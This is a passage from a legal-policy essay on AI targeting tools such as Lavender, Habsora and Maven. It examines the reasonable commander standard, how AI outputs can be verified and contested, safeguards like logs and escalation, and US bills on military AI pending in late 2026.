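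Israel's military has given a more detailed account in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), which describes two tools it has used in Gaza. Habsora, Hebrew for "the gospel", suggests buildings and other objects that an analyst might investigate. Lavender is a database that cross-references intelligence about members of armed groups. Neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target. An analyst must independently examine the basis for a suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after assessing the expected advantage and harm of that particular attack.

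This contradicts +972 Magazine's report that operators checked only the sex of the people Lavender proposed. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Whether analysts make the required checks depends on the evidence, but the view is worth considering on the assumption that they do.

The view is attractive partly because it does not let a commander blame the machine. It also fits the text of Article 57, which places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". And a commander knows things that may not be in the software's data, such as tomorrow's plan.

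Still, Hegseth's statement concerns who decides, while a compliance claim also concerns the reasons for the decision. An officer who approved a list of targets without reading it would have made a human decision. The view therefore needs a standard for judging the officer's reasons, which its defenders find in the law.

### From Rendulic to Galić

The reasonable commander standard owes much to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose army retreated from Finland into Norway in 1944. Expecting Soviet troops to pursue him, he removed most of the population of Finnmark, a Norwegian province, and destroyed its housing, roads and ports. The pursuit never came on the scale he expected. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces the judgment of the American tribunal at Nuremberg. The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction could well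 have been unnecessary. But they held that they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time", and acquitted him on this charge. He knew little about Soviet intentions, and extreme cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible.

Lawyers call the resulting principle the Rendulic Rule. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* describes it as a rule against second-guessing battlefield decisions made in difficult circumstances with limited information. Historians working from newly discovered documents have since cast serious doubt on whether Rendulic thought the destruction was necessary. A general can easily pass a test of honesty alone if he can give a plausible account of what he was thinking.

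The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) applied a more demanding test to Stanislav Galić, the general whose corps besieged Sarajevo. According to the tribunal's summary of the judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), an attack fails the test of proportionality if "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, using the available information sensibly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A general who sincerely believed his attack was proportionate, but had ignored half his reports, could fail this test. The judges likewise held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, given the circumstances and the information available, that the person is a combatant.

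Judges applying the Galić test disregard hindsight, but they can still rule against a commander. In one shelling, half the victims were soldiers, yet the judges found that when the attack was planned, its expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive.

Both courts were deciding whether to convict someone, which is a narrower question than whether an attack complied with the law. Rendulic's judges said they did not have to determine whether the destruction was actually necessary. In *Galić*, recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence was not. A commander who carelessly trusted a bad score might therefore be innocent of that crime even though his force had failed in its duty to verify the target. A spokesman who says that the force followed the rules is claiming more than that nobody is criminally liable.

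### Why the standard can excuse a wrong output

Suppose a scout sees irrigation pipe in a warehouse and reports it as missile parts. The commander compares the report with his other intelligence, finds nothing that contradicts it, and orders the strike. If he used the information available to him reasonably, the standard excuses his mistake. He did not need to know how the scout had confused the two.

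An AI output can be part of the information a commander reasons from, even if it is wrong and nobody can explain it. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators of the school strike in Minab would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including the output of any AI system involved. They could try to answer that without reconstructing the model's calculations.

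They would still want to know what the commander had asked about the output. The tribunal that acquitted Rendulic also held that a general commanding occupied territory must demand further reports if those he receives are plainly inadequate, and that he cannot use his own failure to ask as a defence. The judges were addressing generals who claimed not to know about crimes in their territory, so this duty does not transfer directly to a targeting decision made in minutes. But the reasoning is persuasive here too. A message containing only "fighter, 0.87" is plainly inadequate, and a commander who has time to ask what supports it but does not has made poor use of the information available to him.

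If a commander asks why an AI system produced its output and nobody can tell him, he can still apply the law to the facts it supplied, since that doesn't require understanding the software. To judge whether those facts are reliable, however, he needs either a good test record for the software or evidence from another source. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats these as separate parts of the duty to verify a target, which consists of gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and singling out the particular person or object. Sari is writing about weapons that select their own targets, but the division is useful here too.

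### Leads and grounds

An AI system's output is a lead when people use it to decide where to look, and a ground when it forms part of their case that the target is lawful. If the system flags a warehouse and a drone then films missile parts inside, the flag is only a lead, because the case for attacking would be just as strong if an anonymous letter had prompted the search.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes Habsora as a source of leads. An analyst interested in a particular man can use it to find a place that may also be relevant, which in Gaza would probably be his family's home. The essay argues that the tools could be a useful starting point if the IDF had enough analysts to study each location and each of the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly recommended.

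Checking targets independently could take a lot of analysts. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led US Central Command, has said that the command built a system able to handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. If each check took an analyst two hours (an invented figure), a thousand targets a day would require 250 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A force that bought the software to save staff would be reluctant to pay for them.

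In the IDF's account, the analyst examines a Habsora suggestion against the sources behind it and adds other relevant sources. Her examination is not fully independent if she relies on the same records as the software, and she may then repeat its mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An analyst who rereads the same data may catch a bad inference, but she usually needs another source to catch bad data.

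A lead can also bias the check that follows it. Suppose an analyst looks for 20 suspicious signs in a man's records, and each appears by chance in 5 per cent of civilians. If the signs are independent, a civilian has a 64 per cent chance of showing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). An analyst who already suspects him may report any sign she finds as corroboration. To check fairly, she must also count the signs he did not show.

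### What checking requires at each stage

Wolf divides target verification into three stages: legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. The commander's judgment can contribute much more at some stages than at others.

Legal qualification means deciding which people or objects are lawful targets, such as the active members of an armed group. Wolf finds no sign in the reports about Lavender that software made this decision, and few signs that states intend to use software this way. An independent check at this stage is ordinary legal work, such as asking whether the group's cooks count as members.

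Classification means deciding whether a particular person or object belongs to that class. How hard this is to check depends partly on the features the software uses. Some features are facts that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. If software labels a man in a video as carrying ammunition, an analyst can look for it herself. Other features are proxies, which only tend to accompany those facts. A uniform is a proxy, though often a very good one. According to media reports, the proxies Israel used included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. None of these makes anybody a lawful target, so an analyst who confirms that a man has changed his phone four times still hasn't confirmed that he belongs to the armed group.

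Wolf describes two ways for a person to catch a wrong classification. She can look at some of the data the software used and ask whether the result seems right, though he doubts that she could recreate the whole process, because a system may combine many features and she is likely to have little time. Or she can check a feature that the software has not used. The reported check that a proposed target was male is a weak example of this second type, since it would catch women whom the software had wrongly flagged but no wrongly flagged men. Reliable testimony that a man commands a unit would tell her far more.

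Someone also has to choose how closely a person must fit the profile. In one of Wolf's examples, people who fit it completely are targets 99 per cent of the time, but half of all real targets do not fit it completely. Accepting a 90 per cent fit would find more real targets but also flag more civilians. A commander who approves a strike months later may not know that anyone made this choice. To answer fully for the decision, he must be able to defend the threshold too, or get someone to defend it to him.

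Identification and location connect the classified record to an actual person and place. Wolf points out that soldiers who meet their targets face to face usually need only to classify or to identify. Someone who sees an enemy uniform does not need the wearer's name. A system that classifies people from their data, before anyone knows where they are, requires both steps and so adds a chance of error. +972 described a second tool, "Where's Daddy?", that alerted operators when a listed man reached his home. An independent check would require evidence other than the signal that triggered the alert, such as camera footage of his face. Mistakes at this stage can also happen without AI, as when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after mistaking it for another building.

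Sari concludes that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object selected for attack, and continues until someone or something has identified that person or object. A commander who has carefully approved a class of targets has therefore not yet verified any individual target in that class.

### What the system makes seem reasonable

Klaudia Klonowska, a scholar of international law, thinks it is misleading to picture the commander, as we have so far, as someone who receives an output and then judges it. In the Lieber Institute's *Designing for Reasonableness* (2024), she argues that lawyers usually treat reasonableness as a quality of a person, the product of his training, experience and values. She treats it as the result of an arrangement of people, software, procedures and orders. For example, computer vision may process thousands of photographs and show analysts only the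 few that seem to contain a missile vehicle, so the software has influenced what the commander judges before he judges it.

Klonowska adds that a rapid flow of recommendations can make ignoring one feel risky. Hidden processing also makes it hard to judge afterwards whether a decision was reasonable. Reasonableness is judged on the information available at the time, which she takes to include everything the algorithm had access to when it made its selection. Much of that is inaccessible to the people who later examine the decision.

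If "available" information includes everything in the system's databases, a commander is legally responsible for knowing far more than he could ever read. If it includes only what reached his screen, the people who designed the screen help set the legal standard for him. A sensible compromise would hold him responsible for what he could have found by asking, but that also depends on the design.

A defender of the official view can reply that commanders have always relied on staff officers to choose which reports to pass on, and that a court can allow for this. The reply has some force, and Klonowska accepts that earlier technologies also affected what commanders saw. But a commander can ask a staff officer what she left out. And if almost every commander comes to follow the software's recommendations, a court that asks what a reasonable commander would have done may end up judging by a habit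 that the software created. Klonowska suggests that a system offering several courses of action may prompt more reflection than one offering a single answer, which would help a little.

Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, shows how this influence might affect a legal judgment. Her *Deciding with AI Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) considers software that looks for threats in the way people walk. A civilian with a disability may move in a way the training data did not include, and the software may flag him as a possible threat. The software has not classified him as a fighter, but an officer who already expects trouble may do so without noticing how much the flag contributed to that conclusion.

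In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy also expects the standard to change, but to become more objective. Programmers need definite instructions, so states will have to specify how they apply vague rules. Vestner thinks the standard will probably shift from the good faith of a reasonable commander towards statistical certainty at levels fixed in advance, and that this will influence human decisions too. One advantage would be that two commanders with the same evidence could no longer reach opposite conclusions merely because one was more aggressive. Another would be that lawyers could argue about the required level before an attack.

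Yet the shift would undermine the official view, because the commander's own reasons matter much less if a fixed level of probability settles whether a man is a target. Vestner's discussion of civilians who take a direct part in hostilities also shows what might be lost. Under the ICRC's guidance, which remains controversial, a civilian's act counts only if it has a "belligerent nexus", meaning roughly that the person does it to support one side against the other. Vestner says this is difficult to identify because it is closely tied to the person's perceived intent, and thinks it plausible that algorithms will lead states to infer direct participation from observable behaviour or its effects. But a driver's behaviour on the road may not show whether he is taking food to his brother or supplying a unit.

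Klonowska and Vestner could both be right. A state could publish the probability it requires while the data and reasoning behind each person's score remained hidden. Critics would then know the exact standard but would not know whether a particular person had met it.

### Removing the output

The official view holds if the decision would still be justified without the AI system's output. The commander then has grounds that he can state and others can dispute, so the model's opacity is harmless. The legal adviser applies a version of this test when he asks whether he would approve an attack even if there were ten civilians inside instead of the estimated three.

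The test is stricter than a rule that an output must not be the sole basis for a target. Suppose the classifier that flags 90 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians flags a man in a town where 2 per cent of people are fighters. An analyst then finds a second sign, unrelated to the features the classifier used, that is 25 times as common among fighters as among civilians. Together, the flag and the sign make it about 90 per cent likely that he is a fighter. The sign alone makes it about 34 per cent likely. The output was not the sole basis for the target, but a commander who required 90 per cent would have held fire without it.

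If testing supports the classifier's error rates and they hold for people like this man, the 90 per cent figure is correct and a sensible commander would use it. Part of the justification for his decision then comes from the test record, because he is relying on the classifier's tested reliability as well as his own judgment. He can consistently rely on both, provided that he has the record and it applies to the case, but he cannot make up for a missing record by saying that the decision was his.

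The test itself is not a rule of law either. Article 57 requires only feasible checks, and Wolf reads a check as feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. If a mobile launcher is about to fire on a city, a commander may reasonably act on an output that he has no time to confirm. His force could then truthfully claim that he acted reasonably on the information he had, but not that he had independent grounds that others could dispute.

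Someone must also have weighed the evidence that remains once the AI's output is set aside. If a file contains photographs that establish the target beyond doubt but nobody opened them, the force was lucky and did not verify anything. The remaining evidence must be a fair sample as well. If the software retrieved three pictures of trucks at night and passed over 40 of bread deliveries, the delivery pictures would still be missing after its label was deleted from the report. To remove the output's influence properly, someone has to search for evidence that the building is civilian.

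How easily a decision passes the test depends on the type of output.

| Output | What would remain without it | Whether the decision could stand |
|---|---|---|
| A box around a vehicle in drone footage | The footage | Usually, if the picture is clear enough for an analyst to judge |
| A summary written by a language model | The original reports | Yes, if the reports are sufficient and somebody reads them |
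| A ranking by military value | The commander's plan and intelligence about the target | Yes, if he can argue for the advantage himself |
| An estimate of how many civilians are inside | Footage, local knowledge and other reports | Sometimes, though cameras may miss people who stay indoors |
| An alert that a wanted man has come home | Whatever cameras or observers show | Only if they establish that he is there |
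| A suspicion based on patterns in phone and travel records | A mass of records, each of which means little | Rarely, unless there is separate evidence about the person |

Pattern-based suspicion is difficult for an analyst to assess because the evidence comes from comparing many people's records. The IDF says that its tools produce no intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise access. That could be true of every record and still not help her, because she could open any one person's call history but could not read the records of more than two million people and notice which combinations of habits set fighters apart.

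Patterns do not always cause this trouble. Klonowska mentions algorithms that detect ships straying from their usual routes. A patrol can go and look at such a ship, and what it sees can replace the output as the reason for acting. There may be no comparable way to check on the man who shares a WhatsApp group with a militant and has changed his phone and his address. Many civilians in a territory under bombardment move house and replace their phones, so an analyst can confirm all three facts about him and still have only a weak case. If the commander has no other evidence, he can explain why he chose this man only by saying that the rating was high.

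## The view that procedures around the system can make its output contestable

When a commander can say only that the system gave a man a high rating, other people have contributed to that problem. An analyst passed the file on, a lawyer read it, and someone decided long before what such a file had to contain. Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former army officer (not the Gary Corn who advised the Joint Chiefs), argues that process is itself a precaution. If he is right, the staff's routine for gathering information and checking targets helps protect civilians, just as choosing a smaller bomb does. A force would then have to examine how its staff works as well as what the commander was thinking when he approved the strike.

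Applied to AI, the argument is that people need to be able to contest the decision, and the model is only one part of that decision. A staff may use a component nobody understands, as long as someone can see what evidence a target nomination depends on, dispute it, and have the strike changed or stopped. People who hold this view can admit that some outputs can't be challenged today, but they think better procedures would fix most of this problem.

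Conventional planning gives this view some support. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, which builds in checks and balances. He says that with AI it is almost impossible to understand how a decision came about. A logistics officer would ask why trucks were delivering flour to a missile depot, even without a rule telling her to. If software takes over her part of the work, someone has to write a rule requiring that check.

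### What each safeguard lets people dispute

The easiest safeguard to add is a link from every claim in a nomination to the record behind it, with that record's date. Even a lawyer who knows nothing about the model can then see that the label "missile depot" comes from a four-year-old report, and object that nobody has checked the site since. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a US Senate bill by Adam Schiff, would require systems to give operators prompt feedback on "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". Links are less useful when a suspicion is based on patterns in phone records, because the links lead to thousands of separate entries. A language model can also link a claim to a report that doesn't support it, so somebody has to check the report.

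A second safeguard is for an analyst to write down what she makes of the evidence before she sees the system's answer. If she has written "food distribution, probably a bakery" and the system labels the building a "depot", the commander knows they disagree and can ask for the evidence behind both judgements, or at least behind hers. An investigator can later see whether the software changed her mind. This is harder to arrange when the software found the building, since nobody had looked at it before. The staff could then show an analyst the building among five that the system did not flag, as in a police line-up. If she sees nothing to set it apart, the case for attacking it depends on the system's label. If she picks it out, that is some evidence for the label, though she would do so one time in six by guessing.

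An independent second reviewer can dispute the first analyst's interpretation as well as the software's output. She needs different evidence, or she may repeat the same mistake. She also needs a different position, because a reviewer whose superior counts approved targets has a reason to approve them. Schiff's bill would require "independent review and analysis" before a system's use against previously unauthorised targets, but it gives the job to the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system. That officer is independent of the software and has the rank to refuse it, but he also answers for the mission, so he is in a poor position to ask whether pressure to complete it is leading everyone to approve.

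Lawyers and analysts can already object, but an objection made aloud in a busy operations room leaves no record. If the rules require staff to record the objection and the commander's answer, the commander has to give one, and a reviewer can judge it later. Estlund thinks a soldier's duty to follow a mistaken order may depend on whether someone duly considered his objection, and this record would show whether anyone had. Another Senate bill, Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would let operators report concerns "without fear of reprisal", but it covers concerns about a system's reliability and how well its interface works. An operator who thinks the system is generally sound but has mistaken a bakery for a target would need some other protection.

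Escalation sends doubtful outputs to someone with more time or authority. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a comparison of the bills before Congress, reports that one by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require escalation for uncertain or anomalous outputs. This lets a senior officer dispute cases that a junior one might approve too readily, but only if the system marks its errors as uncertain. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and marks 100 as uncertain, of which 30 are wrong. If 3 per cent of the other 900 are also wrong, escalation brings 30 of the 57 mistakes to a senior officer's attention, and the remaining 27 go through looking safe because they were not marked. A better rule would also escalate a random sample, every case in which a person objects, and every building of a kind that civilians normally use, regardless of the confidence level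 the system assigns.

Preserving logs and model versions helps people who investigate a strike afterward. The exact version of the model is easy to lose. After a change of language model like the one in Maven in 2026, an investigator cannot test the old model's summary by querying the new one. The contract therefore has to require the company to keep old versions or hand them over. With the logs and the original model, a reviewer can dispute the staff's account of what they knew.

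Schiff's bill would require a new review when a system's algorithms change materially, but it exempts semi-autonomous systems from this requirement, including those that point out and rank targets for a human operator. If the bill covered a decision-support system at all, the system would probably be exempt from a new review when its language model changed. The bill's separate requirement for continuous monitoring would still apply.

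Disclosure after a strike is the only one of these safeguards that reaches the survivor. If a force tells her that it classified the building as a depot because of truck traffic at night, she can answer that bakers work at night, and she may have the delivery notes to prove it. Without disclosure, she could not have guessed that the traffic was the point in dispute. According to Just Security, the congressional bills give little guidance on what records a force would need to explain a strike to affected civilians, and none deals with reviews of harm to which AI contributed. Kelly's bill would set up a repository of incidents, but it would report the trends to congressional committees in classified briefings.

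These procedures take time, and forces bought the software to save time, but the extra work is smaller than it may seem. Just Security quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that a version of the chatbot Grok contributed to Maven workflows for strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Having a second reviewer spend half an hour on each target would have added 1,000 hours of work, which about 31 people could have done in four days of eight-hour shifts. That is more people than the whole targeting cell had in the US Army's exercises with Maven, but a tiny fraction of the number in the 2003 cell used for comparison. A force that had prepared many of the target files before the war could have spread the reviews over months.

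A staff facing a launcher that is about to fire cannot spare half an hour for a check. But Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party "should not be able to manufacture the very time pressure" that it then uses as an excuse. A force that chose a fast method of warfare, when the enemy did not impose the pace, cannot claim that its own hurry made a check unfeasible. This seems right for most planned strikes. It is less clear when speed itself gives an advantage, such as when a force can destroy aircraft before they take off, because military considerations affect what is feasible.

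### The rules and proposals in late 2026

The existing rules that address understanding and traceability most directly are policies and political promises. NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and later revised, includes a principle of explainability and traceability under which AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent". It lists review procedures among the means of achieving this, so it already leans towards the procedural view. But the strategy creates no legal duty, and each ally decides what counts as appropriate.

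The US-led political declaration on military AI is not binding, though 54 states had endorsed it by September 2024. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, quotes its requirement that data sources, design procedures and documentation be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Because this requires access only for defence personnel, a state can honour the declaration in full without showing anything to a court, a legislator or a survivor.

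Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) is more practical. It is Ministry of Defence policy, which the ministry can change without asking Parliament. It tells project teams to identify the groups that interact with an AI capability or its development, and "to determine the level of understanding they require". This is a sensible start, because an analyst who checks labels and a general who approves strikes need to understand different things. But a woman living beside a warehouse does not interact with the capability in any ordinary sense, so a team could follow the instruction carefully without considering her.

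JSP 936 also gives little guidance on what the law requires people to understand. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in the part of JSP 936 that covers both. A team could therefore work out what an operator needs to know to use the system responsibly without asking what she needs to know to verify a target under Article 57.

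US Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon's own staff, but it is only policy. It requires people who authorise or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in line with the law and the rules of engagement. Because the directive is about weapons, it may not cover a system that drafts target lists for officers. The House of Representatives' version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, would close this gap by requiring the Pentagon to extend the directive to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this includes planning and target development. The Pentagon would write the details of the revision, which, according to Just Security, would have to address auditability and traceability.

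The Senate Armed Services Committee's version puts more into the law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that covered systems would have to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and keep records of target selection data and logic. Just Security adds that the Pentagon would have to train people to question, override or disengage AI outputs. This is the closest the American texts come to requiring that users be able to contest outputs. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the text would also essentially ban using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that repeats the directive's undefined standard.

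Most of the committee's wording comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial portions from Kelly's. Kelly's and Schiff's bills both went to the committee in June 2026 and would require the Pentagon to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions. Kelly's duties apply "to the maximum extent practicable". Schiff's bill would require systems to be "explainable to the greatest extent possible" to personnel with the right clearance, so a model that nobody can explain would still comply. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin relies on prohibitions instead, and uses the error-rate test as a condition for waiving one of them.

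None of this had become law by the end of November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, records that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own. Committee staff were working on a compromise, and a column of 28 November by Huber (2026), *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, describes the negotiations as still under way. If Congress enacts nothing by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and Congress must start again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in the midterm elections. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so his wording has a fair chance of appearing in a later bill if this one fails.

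The defence law for 2026, which is in force, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The framework could help officials reject a bad model, but nobody could use it to challenge a particular target.

*Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), calls for "responsibility by design", meaning that developers should build ethical and legal compliance into a system from the earliest stage. The commission, which the Dutch government launched in 2023, has no power to bind anyone. Procedures depend on these early design choices more than their advocates usually admit. If the engineers did not design the software to store the date of each image, no rule can enable the lawyer to see that date in the system. Sari and Evans point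 out that companies drive much of military AI development and have no obligation of their own to make their products comply with the law of armed conflict. They want the British ministry to tell companies early what it will require.

The UN General Assembly affirmed in December 2024 that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Resolution 79/239 passed by 159 votes to two, but it does not specify what the law requires of a system whose workings nobody can see. A later resolution led to informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Treaty talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter drawing on press reports, reports that the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in November 2026 to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. They avoided the word "negotiate",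 and the instrument may create no legal obligations. It would probably not cover decision-support systems, because it concerns weapons that select and attack targets without a person making the final decision.

At the Geneva talks, Human Rights Watch asked states to immediately stop using AI of any kind "as the basis for targeting decisions" until they have, among other things, required "predictability, reliability, explainability, and traceability in all systems". The proposed moratorium has no legal force. Like the procedural view, it assumes that rules and guarantees could one day make such systems acceptable. The two differ on what militaries may do in the meantime, and on who bears the risk while militaries find out which procedures work.

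The moratorium's scope depends on what "the basis" means. If it covers only outputs that serve as grounds, a force could keep using software for leads, as the IDF says it already does. If it also covers leads, the moratorium would stop most use of AI in targeting. Human Rights Watch's worry that people defer to outputs, even wrong ones, suggests the broader reading. Supporters of military AI would object that a pause would also harm people if the software would have prevented mistakes. Their case would be stronger if they published evidence that it prevents them.

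| Rule or proposal | Standing at the end of November 2026 | Who could use it to contest an output |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principle | Political commitment | Soldiers and internal reviewers, as far as each ally allows |
| US-led declaration | Political commitment | Each state's own defence personnel |
| JSP 936 | UK ministry policy, in force | Operators and others who work with the system |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy, in force for weapons | Commanders and operators |
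| House revision of the directive | Passed by the House, not law | The chain of command and auditors |
| Senate committee text | Awaiting a final bill | Operators, through training; reviewers, through records |
| Kelly's bill | Not law; parts are in the Senate text | Operators and reviewers; survivors indirectly, through a civilian harm office |
| Schiff's bill | Not law | Operators, through data feedback; cleared reviewers |
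| Gillibrand's bill | Not law | Officers who receive uncertain cases; auditors |
| Slotkin's bill | Not law; its prohibitions are in the Senate text | Nobody directly, as it bans certain uses |
| Global Commission | Recommendations | Mainly officials who set requirements for developers |
| UN talks | No binding rule on decision support | Nobody yet |
| Human Rights Watch's moratorium | A call to states | Everyone, including survivors, through transparency and redress |

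Survivors appear in only two rows, and in one of them only indirectly.

### Logs and reasons

American bills call for records of "decision logic". Such a record can include an older program's rule, but for a learned model it could include only the numerical settings. Critics can therefore argue that a log preserves the model's inputs and outputs but not the reasoning that connects them.

Sari and Evans share Sullivan's concern about operators who do not know how a system weighed the facts. If these operators rely on its output anyway, they risk breaching the law because the output may be wrong. Even if it is right, the law may have required them to satisfy themselves of that first.

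People can dispute a great deal without knowing the model's reasons. Human Rights Watch's account of opacity covers complexity, secrecy and lack of time. It also covers cases where users do not know what data went into a system, where they do not know how its components affected one another, and where nobody documented the process. Links and logs can reduce these last three problems, and many mistaken target nominations probably result from one of them. For example, people can show that the old report on the warehouse is out of date without knowing how the model used it.

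Investigators who have kept the exact model can also experiment on it. Suppose it ranked the warehouse first among 200 sites, but the warehouse drops to 90th when they remove the pictures taken at night and run it again. The ranking therefore depended on traffic at night. They still cannot say how the model used the pictures, but they can dispute the ranking by asking whether any bakery with traffic at night would also rank high.

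The method works less well for the motorcyclist. If his score came from 400 features, removing any one of them may change nothing, because others carry much the same information. Testing every pair would take 79,800 runs, and the score may depend on a combination of ten. Language models pose a different problem because they may produce a different summary each time. Asking the model to write down its reasons would fill the gap in the log only if its explanation was faithful.

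A better reply concerns the commander. The compliance claim is about his grounds, and he can write those down. A reviewer can then see from the log whether he had footage of missile parts or only a score without a test record, and in the second case can condemn the decision without finding out why the score was high. This is a real gain, because without the log nobody could tell a well-founded claim from an unfounded one. But it comes too late for the man on the motorcycle, unless a rule makes the commander write his grounds before the strike and forbids him to proceed when he can write only the score.

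### When review becomes a formality

Just Security warns that human oversight may become a "procedural formality" if operators defer to AI and lose the skill to judge it. It asks whether someone who must validate hundreds of recommendations quickly can exercise independent judgment. People can also fill in a box marked "rationale" without thinking, and they will probably start pasting in the same sentence after a few weeks.

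An empty procedure can also do harm that having no procedure would not. A court or legislator who receives a full file, with a second signature and a paragraph of reasons, tends to assume that somebody thought about the decision. The reasonable commander standard makes this worse, because following the usual steps looks reasonable. Abiri's warning about "legitimacy-washing" applies here, since the safeguards that look thorough on paper do the most to make an unexamined decision seem legitimate.

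Advocates can reply that a force can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. Suppose they approve 990 of 1,000 nominations. That could mean the nominations are excellent or that nobody is reading them. The force then adds 40 files with planted faults, such as an old photograph or a misread address. If reviewers stop 36 of them, their approval is some evidence that a nomination is sound, but if they stop only four, it is very little evidence. The force could publish the result without revealing any targets. Leaving false targets in a system connected to weapons would be reckless, so most of this testing would have to happen in exercises. People know they are being tested there and take more care, so the result would somewhat overstate how carefully they review real nominations.

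Congress has shown some interest in this kind of question. Another bill, by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to find out when AI improves and when it degrades the performance of the people who use it. But the administration has proposed, the Arms Control Association reports, a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test systems under the Senate committee's text, although testing requires staff to plant the faults and count the misses.

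Records also make it easier to expose approval that has become an empty routine. Approvals made seconds apart, or 300 identical rationales, are hard to explain away. But they embarrass nobody if only the force itself reads the records, and a classified summary of trends would probably leave out such details.

An objection's weight depends mostly on what happens when the commander disagrees with it. Kelly's bill protects the person who reports a concern, but does not require a strike to wait for an answer. A stronger rule would send the decision up one rank whenever a lawyer's or analyst's written objection remained unresolved. Armed forces already do something similar when they expect many civilian deaths, so targeting staff would be familiar with the idea. The rule would delay few strikes if objections were rare. However, commanders might pressure their staff not to object, which is a reason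 to have someone outside the chain of command count the objections.

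## Who can demand reasons after a strike

After a strike, the military force holds the staff's written objections, the target file, the logs and anything the commander wrote down. Anyone outside the chain of command who wants to test the force's claim that the strike was lawful must first persuade or compel it to open these records.

The four views disagree about what the force should have to show after a strike. Critics of uncontestable outputs want the grounds for the particular strike, while advocates of tested reliability would accept the system's test record. Defenders of the commander's judgment want the commander's reasons, and defenders of procedure want a record of every step. Existing law lets investigators and some courts ask for reasons, but gives survivors very little power to do so.

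### Duties to investigate

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches (the most serious violations) and to prosecute them or hand them over. Additional Protocol I adds certain wilful attacks on civilians to the grave breaches and requires commanders to report breaches by their forces. According to the ICRC, customary law requires states to investigate war crimes their own forces may have committed.

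These duties begin when there is a suspicion of crime. A destroyed bakery does not by itself create one, because the law allows for reasonable mistakes. Judging whether a mistake was reasonable requires examining the grounds for the strike. A force that decides against a full investigation has usually read its own file and found the grounds sufficient, and the survivor cannot read the file to argue otherwise. Software may make it easier to close a case at this stage, because there may be no obvious person to suspect if a wrong label in a database led to the strike.

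The treaties also contain little detail on how to investigate. The Geneva Academy, a research institute, began work on guidelines in 2014, and the ICRC joined it in 2017. According to the ICRC's *Guidelines on investigating violations of IHL*, detailed international standards were lacking and states investigated in very different ways. The two organisations published 16 non-binding guidelines in 2019, each with a commentary. These cover recording information, deciding which incidents need investigation, and the structure and procedure of the investigating body. They apply to administrative inquiries as well as criminal ones. Administrative inquiries suit mistakes involving software because they can establish what went wrong without first identifying a suspect.

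Neither treaties nor custom gives people injured in an attack a general right to learn the reasons for it. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state that violates the law liable to pay compensation, but governments have traditionally settled such claims with each other. Many armed forces pay families without admitting fault or explaining the attack. European human rights law goes further by requiring investigators of a killing to involve the next of kin as far as needed to protect their interests. This duty applies only if the victim was within a European state's jurisdiction, which is often disputed in cases of aerial bombing.

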